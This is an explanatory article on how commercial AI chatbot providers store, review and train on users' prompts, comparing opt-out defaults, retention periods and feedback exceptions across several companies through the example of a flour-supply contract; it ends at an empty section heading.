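# Training on user prompts: opt-out defaults and checkable privacy commitments in commercial AI services

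## What happens to a prompt after it is sent?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and through programming interfaces that let other software send requests. The text a customer sends is called a prompt. The company that runs the service, called the provider, receives every prompt and can use it for purposes other than answering it, such as training later models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what a model writes.

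Providers want users' prompts because they show what people ask for and where the answers go wrong. Users may well object, since prompts can contain medical worries, unpublished work or other people's names. Whether the provider uses the data usually depends on the default, the rule that applies when the user makes no choice. Under an opt-out default, the provider uses the data unless the user refuses. Under an opt-in default, it uses the data only if the user agrees.

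Whether a provider trains on prompts by default tends to depend on the type of account. Consumer services are free or paid accounts for individuals, including personal ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, while organisations buy business services under commercial terms. As of late 2026, OpenAI may train on what people type into consumer accounts, depending on their settings, but does not train on business content unless the organisation decides to share it.

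### The path of a contract

Suppose the owner of a small flour business pastes a draft supply contract into a personal chatbot account and asks whether the termination clause is fair. The contract names both companies and their directors. It also contains a pricing formula the owner invented, which ties the price of flour to the amount of bread the buyer throws away.

The app sends the text to the provider's servers, where software adds the provider's standing instructions and any earlier messages, then splits everything into tokens, the word fragments the model works with. The model computes its reply one token at a time. Its parameters stay fixed during this process, so answering a question about the contract does not train it. The model appears to remember the contract during the conversation only because the software resends the earlier text with each new question.

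The provider then stores the conversation data: the prompt, any uploaded files, the reply, and any feedback the owner gives on it. The retention period is how long the provider keeps this data. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late 2026, a saved chat, archived or not, stays until the user deletes it or a workspace rule removes it. A file can also be stored in the account's library separately from the chat, so an owner who uploaded the contract as a document may have two copies to delete.

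Automated systems screen conversations for prohibited uses. A flour contract ought to pass, but classifiers make mistakes, and a mistaken flag has consequences. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a retention period of up to two years for flagged conversations and up to seven for the scores the classifiers assign to them. The company may also train its safety team's models on flagged chats, as it explains in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

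A person may read the contract too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. One aim was to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, though it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Hundreds of people can read only a small fraction of what more than 900 million users type, so any one contract is unlikely to be read, but if it were, its owner would probably never find out.

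Selection for training is a separate step. If the account's settings allow it, Anthropic detaches the chat from the user's ID, filters or obscures sensitive data, and may keep the de-identified copy in its training pipelines for up to five years. The material covers the entire conversation, including a contract that the user copies into the chat, but not raw files that Claude fetches from a connected service such as Google Drive. The text is then available for training but may never be used to train a model.

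Finally, the owner deletes the chat. It disappears from the account at once, and both OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to erase it from their systems, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Those exceptions can be large. In 2025 a court order in the *New York Times* lawsuit, no longer in force, required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Storage and training are largely separate. The order did not change OpenAI's training policy, as the company correctly said at the time, and switching off training does not delete chats. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy failures in language model systems into five kinds. In one of them, stored transcripts are exposed through a breach or legal proceedings, and the model plays no direct part.

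### Four things that "use" can mean

A provider that promises not to "use" the contract could mean any of four things, and the contract's owner might care about only one.

Training use is any use of conversation data, or of data derived from it, to change a model's parameters. The definition includes derived data because a provider can train on a rating, a rewritten answer or an exercise built from the contract without training on the contract's own sentences. Training can affect everyone who later uses the model.

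A chatbot with a memory feature saves notes from past chats, or searches the chats themselves, and adds what it finds to the text the model receives with a new question. If the owner asks about delivery schedules a month later, the chatbot might bring up the flour contract. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the information stays within the owner's account. OpenAI puts the controls for training and memory in different menus, and turning off training leaves memory on.

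Human review overlaps with training but is not the same thing. A reviewer investigating abuse may read the whole contract without changing any model, whereas a reviewer who grades the chatbot's answer produces training data. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may look at user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, and improve model performance. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons.

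The fourth use is advertising and product analysis. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, but that does not establish whether it uses them to choose which advertisements a person sees. The company offers separate controls for personalisation where advertisements appear. Product analysis includes, for example, counting how many people ask for legal help. One permission can cover several of these uses. When a business customer agrees to share its API data, OpenAI uses it to identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform training.

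### How conversation data changes a model

Providers rarely disclose which training method they apply to chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes ChatGPT as improving through "further training on the conversations people have with it", which could cover several different procedures. In 2026, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman posted a short list of these procedures on X, ordered roughly by regurgitation risk, the chance that the model later repeats the user's text.

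He put pretraining on users' text at the top and called it improper. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Standard legal wording is easy to predict, and at *p* = 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1. The flour formula is much harder to predict, and at *p* = 0.001 the penalty is about 6.9. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, so the most unusual passages have the strongest effect on them. In this contract, those are the passages the owner would least like to see again.

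A text that appears once among trillions of tokens usually leaves a faint trace in a model, because each adjustment averages over many texts. Repetition strengthens the trace. An owner who pastes twenty successive drafts into twenty chats has supplied the formula twenty times, and a filter for exact duplicates may miss the repeats because the drafts differ. Researchers call it memorisation when a model stores a passage closely enough that someone can extract it. Anthropic tells users that models "do not store text like a database". This is right about the mechanism, since a model contains no table of documents, but it does not rule out memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li describe the model in such leaks as a "data-store", and they include user conversations among the data at risk.

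The second route is distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Lambert's course material on training from human feedback describes collecting prompts, having a strong model answer them, and then training the smaller model on those answers. The student can learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token or from sampled answers. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that, with sampled answers, each token changes the student in proportion to how unlikely the student was to produce it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes laboratories that train a large model mainly to generate such training data for their other models.

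User prompts are useful here because they are realistic questions. The contract is input, and training does not usually reward the student for predicting it. Schulman rated the regurgitation risk as low and thought that some companies probably train this way. His rating seems reasonable when the owner asks whether the contract is fair, since the answer might quote a clause or two. It seems less reasonable when the owner asks the chatbot to tidy up the whole document, because the answer is then the contract itself, and the student learns to write it.

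Ratings are a third way for prompts to enter training. A thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies, helps train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. The provider then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The chatbot mostly learns a preference, such as for answers that flag the risky clause first. The reward model, however, trains on the conversation as well as the rating, because the rating has to be matched to the reply it refers to. Companies normally keep reward models internal, which limits what outsiders could extract from them.

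Users can supply this kind of signal without pressing any button. The owner might reply, "No, clause 9 is about late delivery." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that gives the model such a follow-up as extra context and measures how the probabilities of its original answer change. The change shows how the model would have answered if the follow-up had been in its context from the start. The method then trains the model towards that version, so that it gives the better answer without needing the correction. The paper reports improvements when the method was tested on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

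The last route turns a session into a reinforcement learning task. The model attempts a problem many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Software work suits this well because a computer can often check the result. *What I learned this week*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, explains how a company with a coding product could do it. The company would take the code that a user finally accepts as the target and have a new model practise reaching it from the original request. The target may be better than anything the assistant would have produced alone, because the user has corrected the assistant along the way. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which its coding agent, Codex, works. A contract could become a task too, with each attempt scored against the owner's final redraft.

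Schulman considered regurgitation unlikely on this route because reinforcement learning memorises little. The model learns from a score, which carries far less information than a page of text. But he also warned that the method can extract a customer's intellectual property, to an extent that depends on its design. He put copying a user's whole coding environment and revision history at the invasive end. Ranking the routes by regurgitation therefore covers only part of what matters to the owner. A model trained on many attempts to draft a profitable flour contract might learn to suggest pricing by wasted bread without ever reproducing a sentence of the original.

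### Why deleting the chat or the name is not enough

Deleting a chat removes it from storage, but a model trained on that chat holds no corresponding record to delete. Each training step changes a very large number of parameters at once, based on the contract combined with all the other text in the batch, and every later step starts from the changed values. Subtracting the contract's share afterwards would not restore the model that would have existed without it. The dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the contract was used and train again without it, which can mean repeating most of a very expensive run. Machine unlearning techniques use less computation to reduce the influence of particular material on a finished model, but it is hard to show that nothing remains.

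Anthropic states that if a user deletes a chat, the company will not train future models on it, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. Deleting a chat earlier can therefore keep it out of more models. Even after an old model is retired, the chat may still influence a newer model if the old model's answers helped to train the newer one.

A second gap comes from de-identification, which removes names, account numbers and similar details so that data is no longer tied to a person. OpenAI exempts chats from its 30-day deletion if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. This protects the user from a curious reviewer, but it also means that a later deletion request does not remove the de-identified copy.

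De-identification also offers limited protection. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in training data, and the company later released a version for anyone to use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, the released version detects eight categories of personal information, including names, addresses and passwords, but struggles with text in languages other than English and does not guarantee legally compliant anonymisation. OpenAI promises to remove identifiers from training sets "wherever possible".

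Even if the filter removes every director's name, address and phone number from the contract, someone in the trade might still recognise the parties if only one mill in the region sells that grade of flour to a bakery chain of that size. The pricing formula also stays in, because the filter removes only personal information. To keep the formula out of a future model, the owner has to keep the whole conversation out of training or leave the formula out of the prompt.

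## Which providers train on prompts by default, and whose prompts?

Whether the flour contract could end up in a training set depends first on which company's chatbot the owner used, and then on the type of account. Like OpenAI, most large chatbot providers in late 2026 treat personal and business accounts differently. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most large chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. Begeek's French article *Données personnelles* (2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok among them, and treated Meta separately because its rules differ between countries.

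### The rules for personal accounts

The companies differ in how much they put in writing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a rule and tell users where to change the setting. Meta and Amazon were much vaguer in May 2025, when *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) collected the policies of six American developers. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared five chatbots, including Grok, in September 2026.

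| Provider and chatbot | Rule for personal accounts | Where the user changes it | How long the provider keeps chats | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains unless the user opts out | Data Controls in the settings, or the privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, with training on or off | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Asks at sign-up; trains if the user leaves the switch on | Settings, then Privacy | Training on: up to five years, de-identified. Training off: 30 days after deletion | Anthropic, late 2026 |
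| Google (Gemini) | Trains on adults' chats unless the user turns off Keep Activity | Gemini Apps Activity | Setting on: 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers. Setting off: chats stay out of the activity log | Google, August 2026; Google, March 2025, for the periods |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains unless the user opts out | An opt-out that its policy describes | For a limited time | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
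| Meta (Meta AI) | May train on chats | No clear route; EU users can object | As long as Meta needs them | King and colleagues, May 2025; Begeek, September 2026, for the EU |
| xAI (Grok) | Trains by default | "Improve the Model" switch on grok.com | Private chats: up to 30 days | Begeek and Vonk, September 2026 |
| Amazon (Nova) | A notice in the chat window allows training | None specified | Indefinitely, at least in part | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

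The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. Begeek counted Grok among the chatbots that use conversations by default, while Vonk found the switch but no statement from xAI of its default setting. The Microsoft, Meta and Amazon wording is a year and a half old, a long time for documents of this kind.

A provider can change a policy page without changing its rule. In March 2026, OpenAI's page gave ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator as examples of services under its consumer rule. By late 2026, OpenAI had replaced Sora and Operator with Codex and added a warning that if a user rates a reply, the whole conversation can be used for training, even if the user has opted out.

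Google's Keep Activity setting controls both chat history and training. According to Google's notice, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, future chats won't appear in the user's activity or be used to train Google's models when the setting is off, unless the user sends feedback. So a Gemini user who wants a record of past chats apparently has to accept training too. For a single sensitive question, a user can open a temporary or private chat, which all five chatbots that Vonk examined offer and exclude from training. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok keep such chats for up to 30 days, and Gemini for 72 hours.

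Some providers' defaults also depend on the user's age. According to Google's March 2025 page, the activity setting was on by default for users aged 18 or over, while younger users had to turn it on themselves. King and colleagues report that Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and that Anthropic did not allow under-18s to have accounts, though it did not check users' ages. OpenAI and Meta accepted users from age 13 and set out no separate rule for teenagers, so King and colleagues inferred that both probably trained on their chats by default.

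### Individuals and organisations

Whether a provider may train on a prompt depends on the type of account, regardless of what the prompt contains. OpenAI may train on a flour contract that the owner pastes into a personal ChatGPT account, but not on the same contract if a bookkeeper pastes it into the firm's ChatGPT Business workspace. Anthropic also promises not to train on its commercial customers' chats, except those of customers who join its Development Partner Program. Google does not train on Gemini chats from company-managed Workspace accounts by default, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*.

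Customers are exempt from training by default if they sign up on commercial terms, not simply because they pay. King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which paying customers get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for, which is slightly imprecise because plenty of consumers pay. Vonk found that none of the five chatbots distinguished between free and paid personal plans, so a ChatGPT Plus subscriber starts with the same setting as someone who pays nothing.

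The same software can therefore come under either rule. The consumer rule applies to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, when a developer signs in with a Pro subscription, and the commercial rule applies when the developer's company pays for it through the API. A freelancer might work under both rules in one day on the same client's code.

Business data terms can also cover products that look nothing like a business account. When OpenAI opened its API for ChatGPT's model in 2023, one of the first customers was Snap, which used it to build My AI, a chatbot for Snapchat. My AI's users were ordinary consumers, but OpenAI received their messages as a business customer's data, and it was Snap that OpenAI promised not to train on them. Snap's own policy governed what Snap could do with the messages, and OpenAI's page did not cover this.

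The reasons providers treat organisations better are partly inferred. A company's lawyers read the terms, the company may owe its own clients confidentiality, and it can move hundreds of accounts to a competitor. When OpenAI changed its rule for developers, it said it had been listening to their feedback. Individual users have less leverage, and because there are far more of them, their conversations are the larger source of data.

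BGR notes that an employee on a managed Workspace account cannot turn off the saving of activity, because the account's administrator controls that setting. Providers may also keep prompts that they don't train on. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers them. The change affected only commercial customers, because Anthropic already kept chats from personal accounts.

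### How the defaults arose

OpenAI set the pattern in the spring of 2023. Until then, it could train on data developers sent through its API unless they had opted out. On 1 March, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that OpenAI would no longer use this data to improve its services unless the organisation opted in, and would normally keep it for 30 days. The change applied only to new data, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI might already have used earlier data.

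Consumers got a different arrangement on 25 April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data*, 2023). ChatGPT users could now turn off their chat history, and OpenAI would not train its models on conversations started with history off. It would keep those conversations for 30 days, review them only to check for abuse, and then delete them. OpenAI's announcement, *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, also promised a business subscription that would follow the rule for developers. By the end of April, OpenAI's policy was to train on individuals' conversations unless they opted out, and on organisations' data only if they opted in, which is still roughly how things stand.

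In the consumer version of ChatGPT, chat history was on by default, and turning it off removed the sidebar of past conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt out and becomes more business friendly* reported that chats held with history off could not be restored. So anyone who used ChatGPT for ongoing work had a practical reason to leave both history and training on, even if they objected to the training.

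OpenAI separated the chat history and training settings a year later, on 30 April 2024. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* reported that the label also changed, from "Chat History & Training" to "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's post of April 2023 compares the new switch with an "existing opt-out process", so users already had some way to refuse training, though a less convenient one. BGR's claim that early ChatGPT had none therefore seems too strong.

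Anthropic kept training off by default for longer. In June 2024 it wrote that it did not train its generative models on users' data without explicit permission and had never done so (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the default covered both consumers and businesses.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company would not train on a user's prompts or Claude's replies by default. The exceptions were conversations its systems flagged for safety review, material the user reported (for instance, by rating a reply), and cases where the user explicitly opted in.

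On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allowed it. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. Commercial customers, including those who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, kept their existing protection.

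The rule covered only new or resumed chats. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the whole conversation is covered, so a user who reopened an earlier chat to ask one more question would seem to have made all of it available for training, including what they typed under the old promise.

#### Five years or 30 days

Anthropic also extended data retention to five years for users who allowed training, and kept it at 30 days for everyone else. The five-year period applied to any feedback a user submitted, whatever their training setting.

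Anthropic's 30-day retention period is the time it takes to erase a chat that the user has deleted. A chat that the user never deletes presumably stays in the account's history after 30 days, whether or not Anthropic trains on it.

#### The deadline

Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September 2025 to decide. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported at the time that nobody could continue using Claude after the deadline without making a selection. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, as its policy change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, records. The announcement is still dated 28 August but now gives the October deadline, so that page alone doesn't show that the deadline changed.

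The Open Terms Archive, an outside project that stores successive versions of companies' terms, logged the change the day after the announcement. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, gave a third date, 25 September, for the new terms to take effect. The difference of a few days might matter a good deal to someone trying to establish which rule covered a particular conversation, though it hardly matters to most users.

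#### The consent screen

The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* objected to the layout of Anthropic's pop-up, which it described from a screenshot. The pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller type beneath the notice, a switch that allowed training and was already on. A faint "Not now" option let users postpone the decision. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The Decoder also thought the design was unlawful in Europe, which would depend on what counts as consent.

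Anthropic asked Claude users whether it could train on their prompts, and they had to answer to keep using Claude. Strictly, then, it has no rule for people who make no choice. A company with an ordinary opt-out rule doesn't have to ask, and ChatGPT's users got no compulsory screen of this kind. But Anthropic's switch was preset to allow training, so users who pressed the obvious button without touching the small switch agreed to training and five years' storage. Anthropic cannot distinguish them from users who read the notice and were happy to help.

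New users saw a similar screen during sign-up, and Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* found the training option already on. A year later, Vonk could not find a published statement of whether the option starts on or off, and noticed that Claude's pricing page described training as "none by default".

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave two main reasons for wanting the data. Conversations would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and they would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate. The first reason seems plausible, since corrected coding sessions are useful training material. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the old policy already let Anthropic train its safety systems on flagged conversations. It still has some force, because a classifier needs examples of harmless chats to learn not to flag them,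 and flagged conversations are a poor source of those.

Anthropic justified the five-year retention period by pointing to how long models take to build. heise online's *Opt-out required* reported its explanation that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that keeping data consistent over longer periods makes a model's behaviour more stable. This is a good argument for keeping data longer than 30 days, but a 24-month development cycle doesn't as easily justify keeping it for five years. Anthropic may well want to reuse the same conversations across two or more generations of models, which would better explain the longer period.

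In the July 2026 summary in the log of policy changes, Anthropic wrote that its products had evolved but its commitments had not. It listed three: it does not sell users' data, Claude has no advertising, and users can control whether their conversations improve its models. Each of these statements may be true, but the commitment on training had changed since June 2024, from training only with explicit permission to providing a control.

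### The Stanford comparison

King and four Stanford colleagues did the most systematic reading of these policies so far. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates these companies account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and then opened an account with each chatbot to collect whatever a new user would see. This gave them 28 documents, including policies and help pages, with six covering OpenAI's practices alone.

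They then coded the documents, labelling passages by category to compare them. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires companies to disclose, among other things, what personal information they collect and why. The team took a few more from European law and added some of its own for language models, such as whether chats are used for training. One person coded each document and another checked the work. They chose not to use a language model for this.

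They found that all six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Most disclosed something important on a secondary page that their main policy left out. Chats were only part of the training material. Microsoft said it also used data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with advertisements, and Meta said it used posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they might de-identify data, which commits them to little.

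The evidence that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default is weaker for Anthropic and Amazon. The researchers collected the policies in May 2025, when Anthropic still trained on chats only if users opted in, and they counted it only because it announced the change to default training before they published. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats. The researchers counted it because of a notice in the Nova chat window saying that Amazon might keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The paper's summary table lists Amazon's default training as "Not Specified". Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the university's write-up of the paper, dropped the word "appear" and reported that all six train on chats by default.

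The text and the tables also disagree in places. King and colleagues write that Google offers no clear route to opt out, but their table lists one. They write that OpenAI and Amazon may train on uploaded files, but the table marks both as unspecified. They also write that Amazon accepts teenagers, while the table lists it as not accepting them. These discrepancies don't overturn the main result, since Google's setting and OpenAI's rule are easy to confirm on the companies' own pages, but they are a reason to check any table cell before relying on it.

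King and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their sample is small and includes only American developers, so it leaves out Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. They did not code every sub-policy, and apart from Anthropic's change, they describe policies at a single point in time.

A privacy policy mostly sets out what a company permits itself to do, so reading it cannot establish whether the company actually trains on prompts. King and colleagues treat "may train" as meaning that the company does train unless it says otherwise, which is sensible caution for a user but weak evidence of what the company does. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, allowed it to train on conversations that users had rated or that its systems had flagged, yet in June 2024 the company said that it had never used customer data to train its generative models. Both could be true, but an outsider could verify only what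 the policy allowed.

A company may also do more with prompts than its policy allows, and reading the policy won't reveal this. King said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that when a company uses data for training, outsiders do not know what it removes beforehand or how it cleans the rest.

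## What does opting out leave uncovered?

If the owner of the flour business turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's settings, OpenAI promises not to train on the owner's new chats. It can still store them, let its staff read some of them and, in a few situations, train on them. The other large chatbots have similar exceptions, most of which appear only on help pages.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares these exceptions across ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis, who teaches law at Grenoble Alpes University, collected each provider's terms, privacy policy, help pages and product announcements between 1 and 23 February 2026, along with the warnings and switches users see in the app. The study covers adults typing into personal accounts and excludes business accounts, voice modes, and chatbots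 built into larger products, such as Copilot and Meta AI.

Like the Stanford researchers, Christakis read companies' documents and did not inspect their systems. Where the documents were unclear, he reported that instead of guessing. DeepSeek's were the least clear. Its policy gives users the right to refuse training, but Christakis found no clear description of where to do so or what a user would lose by refusing.

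### Earlier chats and separate settings

OpenAI promises only that once a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". This doesn't cover last month's chat containing the contract. OpenAI may already have trained on that chat, and the wording does not rule out training on it later. It is also unclear whether an old chat counts as new if the owner adds a question to it after opting out. Anthropic is a little clearer. According to Christakis, Anthropic's opt-out, like its deletion policy, may not reach finished models or training already under way. To protect the contract, the owner should also delete the earlier chat before OpenAI de-identifies a copy.

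The switch also doesn't cover some activity within the same account. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists a separate control for voice mode, and the main switch doesn't change the Codex setting for coding environments. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also opt out, but OpenAI saves that choice in the browser, so they would have to repeat it on any other device.

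OpenAI runs Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, for users who do more sensitive work. OpenAI says it may train on content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account even if the user has turned training off, and that this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The reason is understandable, since a company that gives some users more latitude will want to learn from how they use it. But security work often involves unfixed flaws, and a user who wants to keep those details out of training has to do the work elsewhere.

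Grok users have two sets of controls, one in the privacy settings of the social network X and one on grok.com. Christakis also points to X's revised terms of service, in force since 15 January 2026, which count prompts and replies as user content and give X a licence to use that content "for any purpose". In his view, this appears to undercut the opt-out. The licence permits such use but doesn't require it, so X could still honour the opt-out. But the terms are hard to reconcile with the opt-out setting, and a user who reads only the settings screen won't know about the broader licence.

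### Rating a reply

Under OpenAI's exception for ratings, a thumbs-down on a poor summary of clause 9 would let the company train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", including the contract. Similarly, after a user rates a Grok response, xAI may use "that conversation and any such conversation related data" for training. Christakis found this caveat on a help page but not beside the switch. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his shorter account of the research, adds that the click overrides the opt-out without warning the user.

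Christakis counts "at least two" providers with this exception for feedback, but there are probably four among the five. In his own table, Gemini's exclusion from training applies only if the user sends no feedback. Mireshghallah and Li reported in 2025 that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Claude also released the conversation for training, whatever the user had chosen in the settings. They found that choosing between two ChatGPT replies had the same effect as rating one. Anthropic also keeps rated conversations for years, though the period has come down from up to ten years, as Mireshghallah and Li recorded, to up to five, as Christakis did.

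There is a reasonable case for the exception, since a rating means little without the reply and a user who presses the button has chosen to send the company something. But the user probably thinks they are sending only a score. A provider could easily make clear what is being sent, as OpenAI already does for developers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, feedback sharing is off until an organisation's owner enables it. After that, a thumbs-down gives the developer the option of sharing the conversation, with a notice that OpenAI may train on it. Christakis wants something similar for everyone, arguing that a click should not override an opt-out, or at the very least that the user should see an unavoidable notice first.

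### Conversations that safety systems flag

Providers don't let users opt out of safety checks, because people who meant to abuse the service would opt out. Detecting abuse doesn't require training on the conversation, but Anthropic reserves the right to do both. If its classifiers flag a chat, it may use the chat to "improve our internal trust and safety models", enforce its policies or "advance our safety research", even if the user has opted out. Training a safety classifier is a fairly contained use, because users never talk to the classifier, but "safety research" could cover much more.

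Christakis calculates that, under Anthropic's retention periods, if its systems flag a chat in 2026, the text could remain until 2028 and the classifier's scores until 2033. The numerical scores help Anthropic see whether a classifier flags chats more or less often over the years. But they also preserve a record that someone's conversation was flagged, up to five years after the text is deleted. If the flag was a mistake, the text that would show this is no longer available.

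Anthropic also condenses individual chats into summaries of an account's activity, which can reveal patterns that no single chat would, such as an automated propaganda campaign. Opting out doesn't appear to affect this either.

### People reading chats

All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people read consumer conversations. At OpenAI, a support agent, a lawyer or someone investigating abuse could still open the chat with the contract in it after the owner had opted out. OpenAI logs all access and limits it to staff and contractors who need it. These safeguards are internal, though, and Christakis notes that users typically can't find out whether anyone has selected a particular chat for review. He suggests that providers tell them, or at least show them a log of the kinds of access.

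Google detaches Gemini chats that its reviewers have seen from the user's account and may keep them for up to three years, even if the user deletes all their activity. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek give no separate retention period for reviewed chats. They may keep them no longer than other chats, or they may keep them longer without saying so.

Google is also the most candid about review. It tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis calls this warning a benchmark for the industry, but users have to open Google's Privacy Hub to see it, so it may reach fewer of them than his praise suggests. By December 2026, one of OpenAI's help pages had a similar line asking people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

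#### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026 Cox revealed Project Lily, a programme in which contractors read and rate ChatGPT conversations. Leaked documents show that the contractors were also training the chatbot not to present itself as human. Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats. The person did not think users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing them.

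The contractors' work counts as model improvement, so under OpenAI's own rules they should not see chats from people who have opted out. Rated chats might be an exception, since OpenAI allows itself to train on those. Users who leave the switch on may have their chats read by contractors, which its label doesn't mention. "Improve the model for everyone" suggests a computer processing text, and the explanation beneath it refers only to training. A user could accept that and still object to a stranger reading about their divorce. Some of Cox's readers will have learnt from the article that they had agreed to human review as well as training.

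### Losing the chat history

Opting out can also make a chatbot less useful. Google uses a single setting to control both saved chats and training. Christakis argues that this pushes people into accepting training, because they use chatbots as a workspace and, when the setting is off, can't return to a draft or a health question where they left off. Outside the UK and the European Economic Area, they also lose features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. Even with the setting off, Google stores each conversation for up to 72 hours.

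Tying chat history to training is unnecessary, since ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their history, with "no restrictions" in OpenAI's words. Christakis treats this as the standard for the others to meet. The most useful number here would be how many Gemini users leave the setting on only to keep their chats, but Christakis did not measure it.

He also criticises Anthropic for tying a five-year storage period to permission for training, though the effect is milder. Claude users who refuse training lose no features, and those who allow it can still shorten the storage period by deleting the conversation.

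### Advertising and temporary chats

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with American adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. Personalised advertising was on by default, and Christakis reports that it let OpenAI choose advertisements using a person's past chats, stored memories and responses to earlier advertisements. If a user turned it off, OpenAI matched advertisements only to the current conversation. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, but OpenAI uses conversations to choose advertisements under either setting.

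Opting out of training doesn't affect advertising, which has its own controls. A flour merchant on the free plan who has opted out might still see an advertisement for accounting software after asking about payment terms. Turning off personalisation doesn't remove advertisements either. To remove them, the user has to move to a more expensive plan or accept tighter limits on free use.

Google and Anthropic showed no ads in their chatbots when Christakis checked, and Anthropic had promoted this in a Super Bowl campaign. Anthropic did not rule out ads in the future, however, and wrote that it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it ever had to reconsider. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, less than two years before the test began.

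A temporary chat avoids most of these problems. OpenAI does not train on it, create memories from it or show advertisements beside it. But if the owner saves a useful answer about the contract, the whole exchange becomes an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings, including the one for training. A temporary chat can also draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before starting.

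People may still read temporary chats. OpenAI keeps copies for 30 days for safety purposes, and Mireshghallah and Li note that xAI can still see Grok's private conversations for moderation. This possible human access is one reason Christakis proposes a stricter "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health.

### Two ways to opt out, and a switch that came back on

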